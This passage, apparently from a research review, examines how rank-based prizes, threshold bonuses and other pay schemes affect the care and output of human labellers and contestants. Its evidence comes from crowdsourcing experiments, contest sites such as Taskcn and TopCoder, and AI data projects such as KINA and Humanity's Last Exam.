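| Straub and colleagues, first study | $1 for beating one rival | Piece rate with the same average pay | No difference |
| Straub and colleagues, third study | $1 for beating one rival, live score shown | Same tournament, rival's score hidden | 2.8 fewer sliders |
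| Barankay, images | None | Same piece rate, rank not revealed | 30% less likely to return, and 22% less productive if they did |
| Rokicki and colleagues | Prizes by rank | Pay per task | Much lower cost for the same work |

Only the first slider study compared payment by rank with another scheme that cost the same, under the same time limit and with the same people. It found no effect. The tweet contests showed a large gain, but the timing, the instructions and the amount of money all differed between the conditions compared. Barankay's experiment found a large fall but offered no prize, so its result does not include any gain that paying for rank might produce.

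The experiments also measured different things. Slider output is work per person in a fixed time, the tweet totals are work per contest, Barankay counted work over repeated visits, and Rokicki and colleagues focused on work per dollar. The same bonus could therefore do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a contest that raised output for an afternoon and then lost a third of its workers would score well in a six-minute experiment.

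Labelling companies care about all four, but their work is slower than any of these tasks. A labeller who compares two long answers and writes a sentence to justify the choice may need several minutes. Skimming can save far more time there than on a five-second tag, so both the gain in speed and the loss of care could be larger than in the tweet contests.

The ranking would also be harder to construct for preference labels. Feyisetan and Simperl scored their contestants against known answers, and they acknowledge that this is circular, because an employer who already has the answers doesn't need the crowd. They suggest using contests for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as the protein-folding puzzles in the online game Foldit, and they consider their method less suitable where the employer wants diverse answers. Preference labelling is a poor fit by both criteria. Anyone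 can produce a label in a second, checking it takes at least as long as making it carefully, and careful people often disagree.

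## Experiments that paid raters for accuracy or agreement

An employer who can score a labeller's work can pay bonuses for accurate answers, agreement with other raters, or passing a set standard, without ranking anyone. Researchers have tested such bonuses on many kinds of online work, and in one small experiment on preference labels. The bonuses often improved the work, though usually modestly, and only on tasks where taking longer produced better answers.

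### Fourteen ways to motivate a rater

In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen financial, social and mixed incentives for online workers doing content analysis, which means judging what some material contains. Most of the incentives had weak effects on accuracy. One was a tournament, but it promised workers only news of the result, not money, so it can't show what a rank-based bonus would do.

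Two did better. Under the first, workers lost money if their answers differed from the majority's. The second was the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each worker gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be among the others. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / share predicted to give it)

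Suppose 35% of labellers choose answer B, but the typical prediction was 25%. B scores ln(35/25), or 0.34, while A scores ln(65/75), or −0.14, even though most people chose A. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who prefers B therefore expects B to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and does best on average by choosing B, provided the others are honest too. Labellers also earn points for accurate predictions.

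Workers probably did not follow this reasoning. *Double or Nothing* (2014), which proposes another scoring rule, warns against expecting people to fully understand a rule when they use it for only a few tasks and earn a few dollars. Shaw and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that accuracy improved when workers had to think about their peers' answers and had money at stake.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) point out in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that the performance bonuses in this experiment were only $0.03, on top of base pay of $0.30. Four of the fourteen incentives tied pay to performance. They differed in whether workers were told about a reward or a penalty, and in whether performance meant accuracy or agreement. Only the penalty for disagreement produced a significant improvement. If none of the fourteen incentives worked, there would still be about an even chance that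 at least one would look significant at the 5% level, so the experiment is weak evidence that penalties work better than rewards.

Paying raters for agreement can raise accuracy when the majority is usually right. For preference labels, penalizing disagreement would discourage honest minority views, as ranking raters by agreement does. The Bayesian Truth Serum can instead reward those views.

### Higher pay without a quality check

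Raising pay per task, with no bonus for quality, mostly increases quantity. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by Mason and Watts (2009) in which workers could do as many tasks as they liked. Those on higher rates finished more tasks, but their work was no better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, because better-paid workers also thought the work was worth more and so felt no better rewarded.

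The form of payment mattered more than the amount. Workers who put images in order and found words among jumbled letters made more effort when they were paid only after finishing a whole bundle of tasks than when they earned an equivalent piece rate. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* cautions that findings of this kind depend on objective criteria for good work, which many judging tasks lack.

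Mao and colleagues also ran their own experiment, on a task in which people can easily miss things. Workers looked at graphs of a star's brightness and marked the brief dips that a passing planet causes. The researchers had added simulated dips to some graphs so that they could measure accuracy. They paid some workers per graph, some for their time and some per dip marked, with roughly equal earnings overall.

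None of these schemes rewarded accuracy, but accuracy and time spent differed significantly between them. Mao and colleagues conclude that an employer with a fixed budget can trade quality for speed by choosing what to pay for. They had to block the most obvious abuse of each scheme by making workers spend at least five seconds on a graph, limiting them to eight marked dips, and ending the session after three minutes of inactivity. An employer who ranks labellers by labels finished would need similar limits, but a minimum time that stops blind clicking on a short answer won't stop skimming on a long one.

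Paying for quantity does less damage if workers are penalised for bad work. Mao and colleagues cite Safelite, a windscreen company that became 44% more productive after moving from hourly wages to piece rates, under a policy that discouraged shoddy installation. A careless preference label is harder to trace to one worker than a cracked windscreen.

### Where a quality bonus helps

Ho and colleagues tried to explain why earlier studies of quality bonuses disagreed. In their first experiment, 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk proofread an article to which the researchers had added 20 typos. Base pay was $0.50 for everyone, and some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Although the standard depends on other workers, this is a threshold bonus because any number of workers can pass.

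Workers with the threshold bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus. A third group, who received the extra $1 regardless of how well they did, also found 1.3 more. The threshold bonus cost $0.97 per worker including base pay, compared with $1.50 for the guaranteed bonus.

The unconditional $1 seems to have worked because workers feared losing it. Employers on Mechanical Turk can reject work and pay nothing. When Ho and colleagues promised full pay to anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos, and those with the unconditional bonus found 1.3 fewer. The promise made no significant difference to workers with the threshold bonus. Among workers guaranteed full pay, the threshold bonus therefore raised the number of typos found by nearly three, instead of 1.3. Labellers on hourly pay don't lose a day's wages over a few bad answers, so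 they may respond more like the workers guaranteed full pay, unless they fear dismissal.

The size of the bonus mattered up to a point. A bonus of $0.05 had little effect, and across all the amounts tested, workers found about 1.4 more typos for each extra $1. Ho and colleagues think the three-cent bonuses of Shaw and colleagues had so little effect because they were too small. They also discuss a study by Yin and co-authors in which bonuses of $0.04 to $0.32, on a base of $0.01, all led to similar quality. Even the smallest of those was four times the base, so workers may already have been putting in as much effort as they were willing to give.

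In a second experiment, some workers could earn the $1 by finding five typos and others by finding 25% of what other workers found. The article had 20 typos, so the two standards were practically the same. But workers given the percentage found 1.9 more typos than those who had to find five, and 1.1 more than those offered no bonus. The workers who had to find five therefore found slightly fewer than those offered no bonus. They seem to have known how little was enough, while those given the percentage couldn't be sure. Workers in a ranked contest also can't know the standard until it ends, which may be one advantage of ranking over a published threshold. Requiring 100% didn't lead workers to find significantly more typos than offering no bonus, perhaps because some gave up.

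Ho and colleagues then tried bonuses of the same size on other work, with the results below.

| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Effect of a $1 threshold bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute | 1.3 more typos |
| Judging whether 20 pairs of images were identical | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per minute | More correct answers than under any other scheme |
| Copying out handwriting | No | No significant difference |
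| Transcribing accented speech | No | No significant difference |

Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the handwriting right, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75.4% of the speech right, so a lack of room can't explain that result. Apparently, people either understood an accent or didn't, and trying harder made no difference.

Of the four tasks, comparing image pairs is the most like preference labelling. In that task, a conditional $1 produced better work than an unconditional $1, which it hadn't done for proofreading. Spending more time probably also improves preference labels when one answer contains an error that a careful reader would find. It may not help when both answers are sound and the choice is a matter of taste. Ho and colleagues advise employers to run a small pilot at fixed pay and plot time against quality before offering a bonus. For preference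 labels, an employer could test whether people who take longer are more likely to make the same choice when they see a pair again.

If quality bonuses work by making people take longer, they reduce throughput. At 0.42 typos a minute, finding 1.3 more would take about three minutes. The tasks lasted just under nine minutes on average, so a worker would finish about a quarter fewer articles per hour. This estimate is rough because slow workers may differ from fast ones in other ways. But Ho and colleagues also describe an experiment by Harris (2011) in which performance bonuses raised both the quality of people's judgements of résumé relevance and the time they spent on them.

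### Base pay and the value of a bigger bonus

Kaynar and Siddiq (2022), in *Estimating Effects of Incentive Contracts*, set each worker's base pay and bonus at random, each between $0.10 and $1.00. They recruited 250 workers in the United States and 250 in India, and 346 of them proofread a 500-word newspaper extract with ten typos. Workers earned the base pay for finding at least 25% of the typos and the bonus for finding at least 75%.

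They then fitted a model in which each worker chooses one of three levels of effort. The table gives the model's predictions of the chance that a worker earns the bonus, not raw success rates.

| Workers | Base pay | With a $0.10 bonus | With a $1.00 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $0.10 | 21% | 36% |
| United States | $1.00 | 34% | 37% |
| India | $0.10 | 9% | 17% |
| India | $1.00 | 18% | 22% |

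A larger bonus helped when base pay was low but hardly mattered when it was high, because the base pay also rewarded quality. In the model, moving from the least effort to the most raises an American worker's chance of earning the base pay from 54% to 80%. When the base is $1, that is worth $0.26, more than the assumed $0.20 cost of the extra effort, so the worker tries hard whatever the bonus. Guaranteed hourly pay doesn't reward quality in this way, so the table doesn't show that a bonus is wasted on well-paid labellers.

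Putting the money into the bonus was also cheaper. For American workers, a $0.10 base with a $1 bonus gave about the same quality as a $1 base with a $0.10 bonus, but the estimates imply that it cost roughly $0.45 per worker instead of $0.80. *Power of Bonus in Pricing for Crowdsourcing* (2018) found a larger saving in another typo experiment, which compared a flat $1.60 with a payment of $0.10 plus $1.40 for anyone who found 90% of the typos. The threshold bonus led to better results and cost $6.80 in total, compared with $43.20 for the flat rate. The exact ratio is uncertain because $43.20 would have paid for only 27 workers at the flat rate.

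Kaynar and Siddiq calculated the most effective way to spend each budget. Even then, raising average pay from $0.10 to $1.00 increased the share of workers who reached the 75% standard by only 8 to 12 percentage points. Most of that gain had come by the time average pay reached $0.30 in the United States and $0.60 in India.

The workers' country mattered as much as their pay. At the low base pay, American workers with the smallest bonus were more likely to reach the standard than Indian workers with the largest. The text was an English newspaper article, so familiarity with English may explain much of the gap. Shaw and colleagues likewise found that workers in India did worse under every incentive tested. Ranking both groups together would therefore create a very unequal contest, which tends to discourage participants.

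### Threshold bonuses for preference labels

Liu and colleagues, who proposed checking whether labellers repeat their own choices, also calculated how well an employer can do by basing pay on the results. Their benchmark is an employer who can see directly how careful each labeller is, whereas a real employer sees only n checked answers. Luck affects those answers and therefore pay, so a labeller who dislikes risk needs extra money to accept the job.

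When an employer checks n answers per labeller, its loss relative to the benchmark shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a threshold bonus and 1/n under linear pay. Liu and colleagues prove that no scheme has a faster rate than linear pay. To halve the loss, an employer that now checks 100 answers per labeller would have to check about 320 under a threshold bonus, but only 200 under linear pay.

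Under a threshold bonus, adding checks helps only slowly because labellers adjust their care in response. If their care stayed fixed, a careful labeller's risk of failing through bad luck would fall exponentially with the number of checks. But a labeller who is almost certain to pass can ease off a little, so care settles just above the standard and some risk of failing always remains.

These results don't settle which scheme is better in practice. Linear pay does well here partly because the employer can lower the base to offset what it pays for average work. Zhang and Schoenebeck did not allow that in their simulations of crowd work, where linear pay was very expensive. Threshold bonuses also worked better than a linear bonus in the 2018 typo experiment.

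The number of checks needed depends heavily on how consistent careful people are. For their main comparison of pay schemes, Liu and colleagues assumed that a careful labeller repeats a choice 99% of the time. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so 68% of the time. If that is normal for careful people, and labellers take care with 90% of their items, the formulas imply that an employer using linear pay needs about 30 times as many repeated items for the same result.

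In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) use gold questions instead and extend the slow rate for threshold bonuses to a wide range of quality scores. They argue that a gold question should have a very certain answer and look like all the other items. To find such questions cheaply, they score the unlabelled pairs with an existing reward model and keep those on which it is most confident. On most of the six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded label for over 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

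In one experiment, 90 people recruited through Prolific each had to choose the safer of two answers to each of nine prompts. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The gold questions looked like the rest for half the participants, but for the other half they contained a line stating which answer to select.

Among people whose gold questions looked ordinary, those who passed got 92.2% of the other items right, and those who failed got 81.1%. Among people who saw the instruction, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking questions identify good labellers better and may also encourage care.

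The experiment supports only part of this. Gold questions did separate better labellers from worse ones. But the difference of about four points between the two gaps (11.1 and 7.0 points) could easily be chance, because its standard error is at least five points with 45 people in each half and seven items per person. The results also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because every participant was offered the same one.

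Two questions are also too few to base pay on. A labeller who is right 90% of the time has an 81% chance of getting both right, and one who is right 80% of the time has a 64% chance. With 50 gold questions and a pass mark of 43, the chances of passing become 88% and 19%. Liu, Cai and colleagues themselves recommend using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred.

Another drawback of their method of choosing questions is that a bonus based on them rewards labellers for agreeing with an existing reward model. If that model wrongly favours long answers, some of its confident choices will be wrong, and careful labellers will lose money for disagreeing with them. The researchers suggest having human experts filter the questions first, but this would still leave close comparisons unchecked.

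### Paying only for a perfect score

*Algorithmic Contract Design for Crowdsourced Ranking* (Frangias, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter contract that requires few checks. An employer who wants to rank a set of items hires people to compare them in pairs. The employer secretly verifies a few of the pairs and pays only the workers who judge all of those correctly. It can give every worker the same verified pairs, so it has to work out each answer only once.

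The number of pairs to verify grows with the logarithm of the number of labellers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labellers answer at random. Each has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting 13 pairs right, so checking 13 pairs would catch all 200 about 98% of the time. With ten times as many labellers, 16 or 17 pairs would be enough. The payment must exceed the cost of the effort, because some people try and still do badly. If 80% of those who try succeed, work that costs a labeller $10 in effort must pay $12.50.

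Frangias and colleagues mention human feedback for language models as one use, but their proof assumes that a good worker is never wrong. On comparisons where nine out of ten careful people choose the same answer, a careful labeller would match the majority on all 13 only 25% of the time. Where 99 out of 100 agree, this rises to 88%. The contract therefore suits questions that almost everyone answers the same way. Labellers would also have to keep the verified pairs secret from one another, which is hard to ensure when thousands of people see the same pairs.

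### A direct test on preference labels

None of these experiments compared a bonus for measured quality with a bonus for rank on the same score. No randomised experiment appears to have paid preference labellers by rank.

A fair test would compare threshold and rank-based bonuses using the same items, scoring method and average pay. The employer could run the threshold group first, then award prizes of the same size to the top scorers in the ranked group, matching the share of people who passed the threshold. Under the Lazear–Rosen model, both groups should put in about equal effort if there are enough contestants, so a clear difference would suggest a factor outside the model, such as stress, discouragement or enjoyment of the contest.

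Such a test would need many separate contests, because the results of labellers who compete with each other are not independent. Ten contests of 50 people would give ten independent observations of a contest's outcome, not 500. The test would also have to let people choose how many items to label. Most of the quality-bonus experiments above fixed the amount of work each person did, so they could measure how much answers improved but not how many fewer answers the employer would get for its money.

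## Field evidence from contests for code and design

Some businesses use online contests to buy work such as translations, programs and logos. The firm announces a prize, strangers submit finished work, and the firm pays for the entry it likes best. Contestants decide whether to enter and when to stop, which few of the experiments on quality bonuses allowed. The contest studies discussed here vary the size of the prize, the number of rivals or the number of prizes, but none compares ranking with another way of paying.

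### Larger prizes on Taskcn

Taskcn is a Chinese contest site founded in 2006. About three-quarters of its tasks had a single winner, who received 80% of the reward while the site kept the rest. Contestants could read each other's submissions unless the owner had protected them with a password.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions*, ran a randomised experiment there. They posted 120 translation tasks and 28 programming tasks for a week each, with a reward of either 100 or 300 yuan (about $15 or $44). In 80 of the translation tasks, they also posed as a contestant and entered an excellent translation early. Graduate students who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the submissions from 1 to 7.

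The translation tasks drew 3,671 submissions from 949 people, but 3,138 were machine translations or copies. The higher reward attracted about ten more submissions per task, three valid and seven invalid. The valid share still rose from roughly one in eight to one in six, and valid translations averaged 0.33 points higher in quality. In the programming tasks, the higher reward attracted about six submissions instead of four, with no significant difference in quality.

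However, the improvement came from better translators choosing the better-paid tasks. Among translations by the same person, the higher reward changed quality by −0.03 points, and the margin of error makes a gain of more than about a quarter of a point unlikely. A company that adds a prize for labellers it already employs can't benefit from this self-selection, although a well-known prize might help it recruit.

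The early strong entry did more harm than the larger reward did good. It lowered the quality of the other valid translations by 0.62 points and reduced their number by 1.3 per task, while the number of invalid ones hardly changed. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that better translators were more likely to stay away. But the same translator's submissions were also 0.61 points worse when a strong entry was already there, so some of those who entered probably took less trouble.

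In the slider tournaments on Mechanical Turk, seeing a strong rival also made people quit. On Taskcn, the people who left were those who did the most valuable work. If labellers respond similarly to a live leaderboard, a strong early leader could discourage the most careful of them, while those who click at random would have less reason to leave because they put in little effort.

### More rivals at TopCoder

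Programmers compete on TopCoder, often for public ratings that employers such as Google and Microsoft use in hiring. In its regular algorithm contests, they have 75 minutes to solve three problems. The points available for a problem fall from the moment a contestant opens it, but code that fails the automatic tests scores nothing. TopCoder can reward speed without rewarding wrong answers because it can check every answer, which an employer of preference labellers can't do.

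The site divides contestants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who compete mainly against each other. Room sizes vary, partly because some people who register don't turn up. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, used this variation to compare rooms working on the same problem. Their data had 9,661 results, each for one room on one problem, across 645 problems.

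Each additional rival lowered the average score by 4.63 points, from a mean of 283. Increasing a room from 15 competitors to 20 would therefore lower the average by about 8% and the share of correct submissions by nearly two percentage points. The average fell by a similar amount in contests with no cash prize, so competition for standing seems to have been enough to produce the effect.

The best score in the room fell by 0.88 points per additional rival, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, had explained why more rivals might affect the best and average results differently. A larger field gives each contestant less reason to try, but it also makes it more likely that someone will find an unusually good solution for the sponsor.

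This second effect should matter most when nobody knows the right approach in advance. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani therefore separated problems that draw on one area of knowledge, such as simple mathematics, from those that combine several.

| Change for each additional rival | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from one area | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems from several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

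Given the standard errors, the small rise in the bottom right-hand corner could be due to chance. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of problem is stronger. Choosing between two AI answers is probably more like the first kind, because a careful labeller rarely needs to discover a new method.

In a later study of the same site, *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) followed 2,775 individual programmers through 755 contests with cash prizes, in which TopCoder had randomly assigned people to rooms. They estimated that when a room grows from 17 to 19 contestants, the least skilled score about the same, most of the others do worse, and only about the top 5% do better.

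Terwiesch and Xu argued that every contestant puts in less effort when more rivals enter. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects their theory and shows that some experts may work harder, as they did at TopCoder. An expert who could comfortably beat a small group of rivals has to work harder to beat a large one. For a contestant of middling skill, an extra rival mostly reduces the chance of winning a prize.

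Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti then fitted a version of Moldovanu and Sela's contest model and simulated increasing a room from 14 to 25 contestants. The average score fell by 41 points, about 15% of the mean, while the maximum rose by 386. That maximum appears to describe a contestant at the top of the skill range, and most rooms don't have one. Few real rooms also had fewer than 16 contestants or more than 20. The earlier study is a safer guide to ordinary rooms because it measured the best score directly, and it found no clear change.

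When the simulated prize money grew in proportion to the number of competitors in the room, the average score rose by 113 points instead of falling. An employer that ranks labellers in larger groups should therefore expect less effort from most of them unless it also increases the prizes.

The researchers also simulated dividing contestants into more leagues by skill. Scores rose near the top of each new league, where people had a better chance of winning, but fell near the bottom, where nobody weaker was close behind. Separate leagues for fast and slow labellers might likewise improve some people's work and worsen others'.

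### Originality in logo contests

Sponsors of logo contests want something they haven't seen before. In *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2018) studied 122 contests from 2013. Each offered a single prize, and the average prize was $250. A typical contest lasted eight days and attracted 96 designs from 33 designers. Sponsors could rate designs from one to five stars during the contest. Designers saw the ratings of their own work and how many designs had received each rating, but not which rival designs had the highest ratings.

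Gross used image-comparison software to score how closely each new design resembled the designer's own best earlier one, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (a match). Designers who already had a five-star rating kept adjusting what the sponsor liked, and their new designs scored 0.36 higher on this scale than those of designers with low ratings or none. When a rival also had five stars, this difference shrank by about half. Designers were most likely to try something new when they had roughly an even chance of winning. Under heavy competition, many stopped submitting.

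Gross couldn't assign ratings at random, but sponsors gave them at unpredictable times. New designs did not resemble an earlier design more closely when it was about to receive a high rating, which suggests that designers were reacting to the ratings themselves. A separate panel of professional designers rated original designs higher on average than variations, but their opinions of the originals also varied more. Competition therefore pushed leading designers towards riskier work. A sponsor can ignore the failed designs, but an employer receives every label from a labeller who takes a risky shortcut.

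Two studies suggest that feedback on the work itself improves later entries, but they disagree about its effect on participation. *Performance feedback in competitive product development* (Gross, 2017) found that feedback reduced participation but improved subsequent designs in 4,294 logo contests. *Idea Generation and the Role of Feedback* reports that accurate daily feedback was associated with higher participation and better entries, on average, in field experiments across six contests. Six contests are too few to settle the disagreement. For labellers, feedback on particular judgements may be more useful than a rank because it shows them what to change.

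### One large prize or ten small ones

In the tweet contests on CrowdFlower, more prizes also meant more prize money, but Bol, LaViers and Sandvik kept the total at $100 in *The Creativity Contest*. They invited online workers to suggest new attention-check questions for surveys, and randomly offered them either one $100 prize or ten $10 prizes. They also varied the judges, who were either fellow workers or people who regularly ran such surveys.

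Dividing the same total prize money into ten prizes, and so among more winners, attracted more participants and more ideas. But participants put in less effort, and their ideas were about 8% less novel and creative on average, though no less useful. This resembles the trade-off predicted for rank-based bonuses, but the experiment changed the number of winners rather than introducing ranking.

The researchers attribute the lower quality partly to reduced effort and partly to people with weaker ideas entering. These two causes are hard to separate because random assignment made the invited groups comparable, but not the people who chose to enter. Ten prizes may have attracted less committed workers without making anyone less careful. An employer who offers a bonus to a fixed workforce would see only the change in effort.

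Contestants also adapted their ideas to the judges. They submitted more useful ideas when the judges were the survey managers, who gave usefulness 2.7 to 4.2 times as much weight as fellow workers did. This helps a sponsor get ideas it can use, but labellers who adapt to an expert's taste hide their own preferences.

### When the buyer keeps everything

A contest sponsor mainly needs one good entry. Gross estimated that one five-star logo adds as much to a designer's chance of winning as nearly 2,000 one-star logos. Preference labels differ far less in value, and a developer trains on nearly all the labels it buys.

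Raters gave valid Taskcn translations about 5 out of 7 and machine translations about 2, which puts the average of all submissions at roughly 2.4. The sponsor could spend some time reading, pick a good translation and ignore the rest, but a buyer who had to use every submission would have got much worse work. Random preference labels are harder to filter out because they look the same as careful ones.

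A contest can also improve the best work while lowering the average. Suppose 20 labellers each judge 500 clear comparisons whose right answers the employer could in principle establish. On steady pay, their accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. A contest inspires some and discourages others, so the average falls to 75% and the standard deviation rises to eight points. If accuracy is normally distributed, the expected results are as follows.

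| | Steady pay | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate of the 20 | 86% | 90% |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Least accurate of the 20 | 74% | 60% |
| Wrong labels out of 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |

A sponsor looking for one excellent result would choose the contest. With a contest, though, the labelling company would get 500 more wrong labels, and its least accurate labeller would make about 200 mistakes instead of about 130. Doubling the number of contestants would raise the expected best accuracy to 92%, but a quarter of the labels would still be wrong if average accuracy stayed at 75%.

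The company could act more like a contest sponsor by discarding its worst labellers' work. But in this example it would have to keep only the best seven of the 20 before their labels were more accurate than those of the best seven on steady pay, which would mean discarding 6,500 of its 10,000 labels. It would also need to identify those seven, and labellers' agreement with an expert on close comparisons would hardly help.

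## Records of AI data projects that ranked their contributors

Several AI projects have rewarded people by rank for writing or checking data, and a few have published figures on what followed. This work is closer to preference labelling than doing sums or designing logos is. But none of the projects assigned pay schemes at random, and most collected exam questions or written text instead of preference labels.

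### Two reviewers and one bonus

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record. It describes the making of KINA, a set of 899 multiple-choice questions in 261 specialised fields for testing language models. Experts wrote the questions, and two reviewers then independently checked each one for factual errors, weak sources and faulty logic. The reviewers were graduate students or industry experts who had passed a two-round entry test.

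Jin and colleagues worried that reviewers paid a fixed amount per question would approve almost anything, because they lose nothing by passing a doubtful question. They call this lazy consensus. To counter it, they had the two reviewers of each question compete in a tournament. Both received base pay, and the one whose review scored higher also received a bonus if the score cleared a minimum.

In their model, each reviewer chooses between low and high effort. High effort costs an extra ΔC and raises the chance of winning the bonus, B, by Δp. The size of Δp depends on how hard the other reviewer works, so the employer should plan for the smaller of the two possible values, Δp_min. High effort then pays for everyone if

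B > ΔC/Δp_min

This is Lazear and Rosen's reasoning applied to a choice between two levels of effort.

Suppose careful checking costs a reviewer an extra $10 in time. Careful reviews score 80 points on average and careless ones 60, luck varies the scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the threshold is 70. The table shows a reviewer's chance of winning the bonus.

| | Other reviewer careful | Other reviewer careless |
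|---|---|---|
| Careful | 45% | 62% |
| Careless | 17% | 26% |
| Gain from care | 28 points | 36 points |

The smaller gain is about 28 points, so the bonus must be just over $35. Without the bar it would have to be about $38, because a careless reviewer would win more often.

Jin and colleagues prove that at least as many reviewers work hard under this scheme as under flat pay, and that the share of reviews meeting any given standard is at least as high. They assume that careful work tends to score higher and that luck affects the two reviewers independently. A strict improvement also requires Δp_min to be above zero, and they acknowledge that very noisy scores or a badly placed bar could prevent this.

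The theorem compares the tournament only with flat pay, so it is not a reason to prefer ranking to a threshold bonus. In the example, paying $27 to every reviewer who meets the threshold would also make careful work worthwhile. These bonuses would cost about $37 a question on average, compared with $33 for a tournament with a $36 prize.

Jin and colleagues intended the bar to stop two reviewers from agreeing to be careless and sharing the bonus, but in this example it is too low. With a $36 prize, two careless reviewers expect about $9 each, while two careful ones expect $16 each but spend $10 on effort, which leaves $6. A reviewer who secretly broke the agreement and was careful would expect $12 after effort, so an agreement about one question would probably collapse. People who review together for months could sustain it more easily. The project therefore also relied on anonymity and random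 audits, and Jin and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't rule out collusion in repeated work.

The same condition can be used to estimate the bonus such a contest would need for preference labels. Suppose two labellers each judge a separate set of 100 comparisons, careful reading costs $50 more than tossing a coin, and the one who matches an expert more often wins. Under the agreement formula of Liu and colleagues, a careful labeller almost always beats a coin-tosser on clear comparisons, so a bonus of just over $100 is enough to make careful reading worthwhile. On close comparisons, the careful labeller wins only 61% of the time, so the bonus has to be about $450. The ratio between these two bonuses is smaller than the 20-fold ratio in the earlier example because these labellers can choose only full care or none.

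### Before and after the bonus

Jin and colleagues paid a flat rate for roughly the first 1,000 submitted questions, then introduced the tournament. Their internal records show the following changes.

| | Flat pay | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that reviewers sent back or rejected | 41% | 58% |
| Flaws that one reviewer found and the other missed | 49% | 32% |
| Approved questions that failed an audit | 8.7% | 3.4% |

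The first row, which Jin and colleagues call the caught-flaw rate, is a share of questions rather than of flaws. Better reviewing can explain only a small part of its rise. Out of every 1,000 submissions, reviewers on flat pay approved 590, of which about 51 would have failed an audit. Under the tournament, they approved 420, of which about 14 would have failed. Reviewers in the tournament therefore approved about 37 fewer flawed questions but returned 170 more questions in total. Unless the auditors missed nearly four out of five flaws, most of those extra returns had another cause. Writers may have submitted worse questions, the project may have raised its standards, or reviewers may have returned sound questions to look thorough.

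The second row is better evidence of care because it doesn't depend directly on how many flaws the writers made. If it covers every flaw that exactly one of the two reviewers found, and reviewers miss flaws independently, then each reviewer found about 67% of the flaws under flat pay and 81% under the tournament. The chance that both missed a flaw would have fallen from 11% to 4%, which fits the fall in audit failures.

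Reviewers probably became more careful, but ranking may not be the reason, because the project introduced audits at the same time as the bonus. It checked a random 5 to 10% of approved questions and penalised both reviewers of any that proved flawed. It could also permanently remove anyone who repeatedly approved bad questions and withhold their pay. A reviewer who stood to lose several weeks' earnings might read carefully even without a bonus.

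The tournament also added money to base pay, so higher earnings could explain part of its effect. It came second, after reviewers had practised on the first 1,000 questions and some of the weakest may have left. Jin and colleagues say they can't exclude trends over time or changes in who did the reviewing, and they describe the result as consistent with their theorem, not proof of it.

Jin and colleagues describe the flat-pay phase as having no audit, yet report an audit failure rate for it. Somebody presumably checked those questions later, perhaps to a different standard. If the check covered the usual 5 to 10% of approved questions, it included only about 30 to 59 of them, and the reported 8.7% failure rate represents three to five failures. Two or three more or fewer failures would change the comparison considerably.

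It is also not entirely clear what the project ranked. The theorem requires a score for the quality of each review, but in the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, reviewers mark each question on six criteria and the winning score is the weighted total of those marks. Taken literally, this rule gives the bonus to whichever reviewer is more generous to the question. That would encourage lazy consensus, and an employer who copied the rule would be paying labellers to approve everything. The rise in returned questions suggests that the project did something more sensible, such as having a senior reviewer mark the reviews, but Jin and colleagues should have stated such an important rule clearly.

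Jin and colleagues do not report how quickly reviewers worked. The bonus depended on the score for each question, which gave reviewers a reason to slow down, and they couldn't rush through a large batch because they could hold only three to five questions at a time. But under the tournament, first-time approvals fell from 59% of submissions to 42%. Per 1,000 submissions, flat pay produced about 540 first-time approvals that would have passed an audit, and the tournament produced 406, a quarter fewer. Some returned questions were revised and resubmitted, so the final loss was smaller, but the revisions and second reviews took time.

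The collection ran from October to December 2025 and cost about $100,000, or $111 per question in the final set, which pays for far more checking than a preference label normally gets. KINA's reviewers also looked for errors that an auditor could later confirm, whereas an audit could not establish which of two labellers was right about a poem.

### Prizes for questions that defeat AI

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions, gave rank-based prizes to question writers rather than reviewers. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the test with Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize pool of $500,000. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 questions they judged best and $500 for each of the next 500. Half of the money went to the top 50 questions, and moving from 51st place to 50th was worth $4,500. Everyone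 with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

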